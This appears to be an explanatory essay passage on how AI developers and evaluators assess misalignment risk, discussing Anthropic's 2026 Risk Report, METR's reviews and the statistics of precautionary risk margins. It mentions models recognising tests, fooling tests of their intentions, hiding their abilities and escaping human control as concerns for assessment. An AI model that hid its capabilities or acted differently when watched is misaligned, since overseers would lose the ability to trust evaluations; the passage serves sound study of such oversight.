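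Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of an overall safety assessment. One of the eight main claims in its case on misalignment is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of those models. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

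Together, these lines of evidence can justify "very unlikely" only if they do not all depend on the same assumption. If models often recognise tests, both the alignment assessment and the apparent good behaviour of earlier models become weaker evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

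The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

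The review checked what evidence supported the conclusion, as a second reader of the ten papers should, and found that it relied heavily on the model's limited ability rather than on the alignment tests. Limited ability is reassuring even if a model can fool every test of its intentions, provided that it isn't also hiding its abilities. But this reassurance will fade as models improve, so a developer could not apply the same low estimate to a more capable model.

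However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not repeat its tests. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers who see only the reviews a company allows may face the same problem as doctors who see only the published trials.

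Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too closely tied to Anthropic to check it properly, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October review shows that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but not that it would catch every serious error.

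In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence so that outsiders can judge it. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A bare verdict from an evaluator would therefore be hard to check. Outsiders are also more likely to notice an assumption that the company and its evaluator share. But full publication is difficult. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

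### Calibrated or deliberately cautious?

If exploration, selection and shared assumptions all tend to make models look safer than they are, an assessor might want to overstate the risk as a precaution. Some of that adjustment is calibration. Reducing the winning score from 13.2 points to 8.5 corrects a predictable error, and so does raising the risk from 0.002% to 5% because of a doubtful assumption. It is harder to decide whether to add a further margin to the probability after making every known correction.

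The case for a margin is that one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Suppose releasing a safe model does 1 unit of good and releasing a dangerous one does 1,000 units of harm. The developer should then release a model only if the risk is below about 0.1%. No assessor has a track record that could show their estimates are calibrated at that level. Even 3,000 comparable releases without a disaster would only just rule out a risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

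The developer can allow for this by lowering the threshold, for example to 0.03%, without changing the estimate. If the assessors change the estimate instead, nobody can tell how much caution it contains. If four people contribute to an estimate in turn and each triples it to be safe, a true risk of 0.05% becomes an estimate of about 4%. The developer would then reject a model that was under the original threshold, and could hardly distinguish it from the model with a real 5% risk. People who suspected that the estimates were inflated might discount them all, including the accurate ones.

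A low estimate can also be right when the evidence for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. The claim relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. A developer could therefore require good evidence as well as a low probability before a release. In the earlier example, it could require the risk to stay below the threshold even if any one assumption is false.

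METR made a similar distinction in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.
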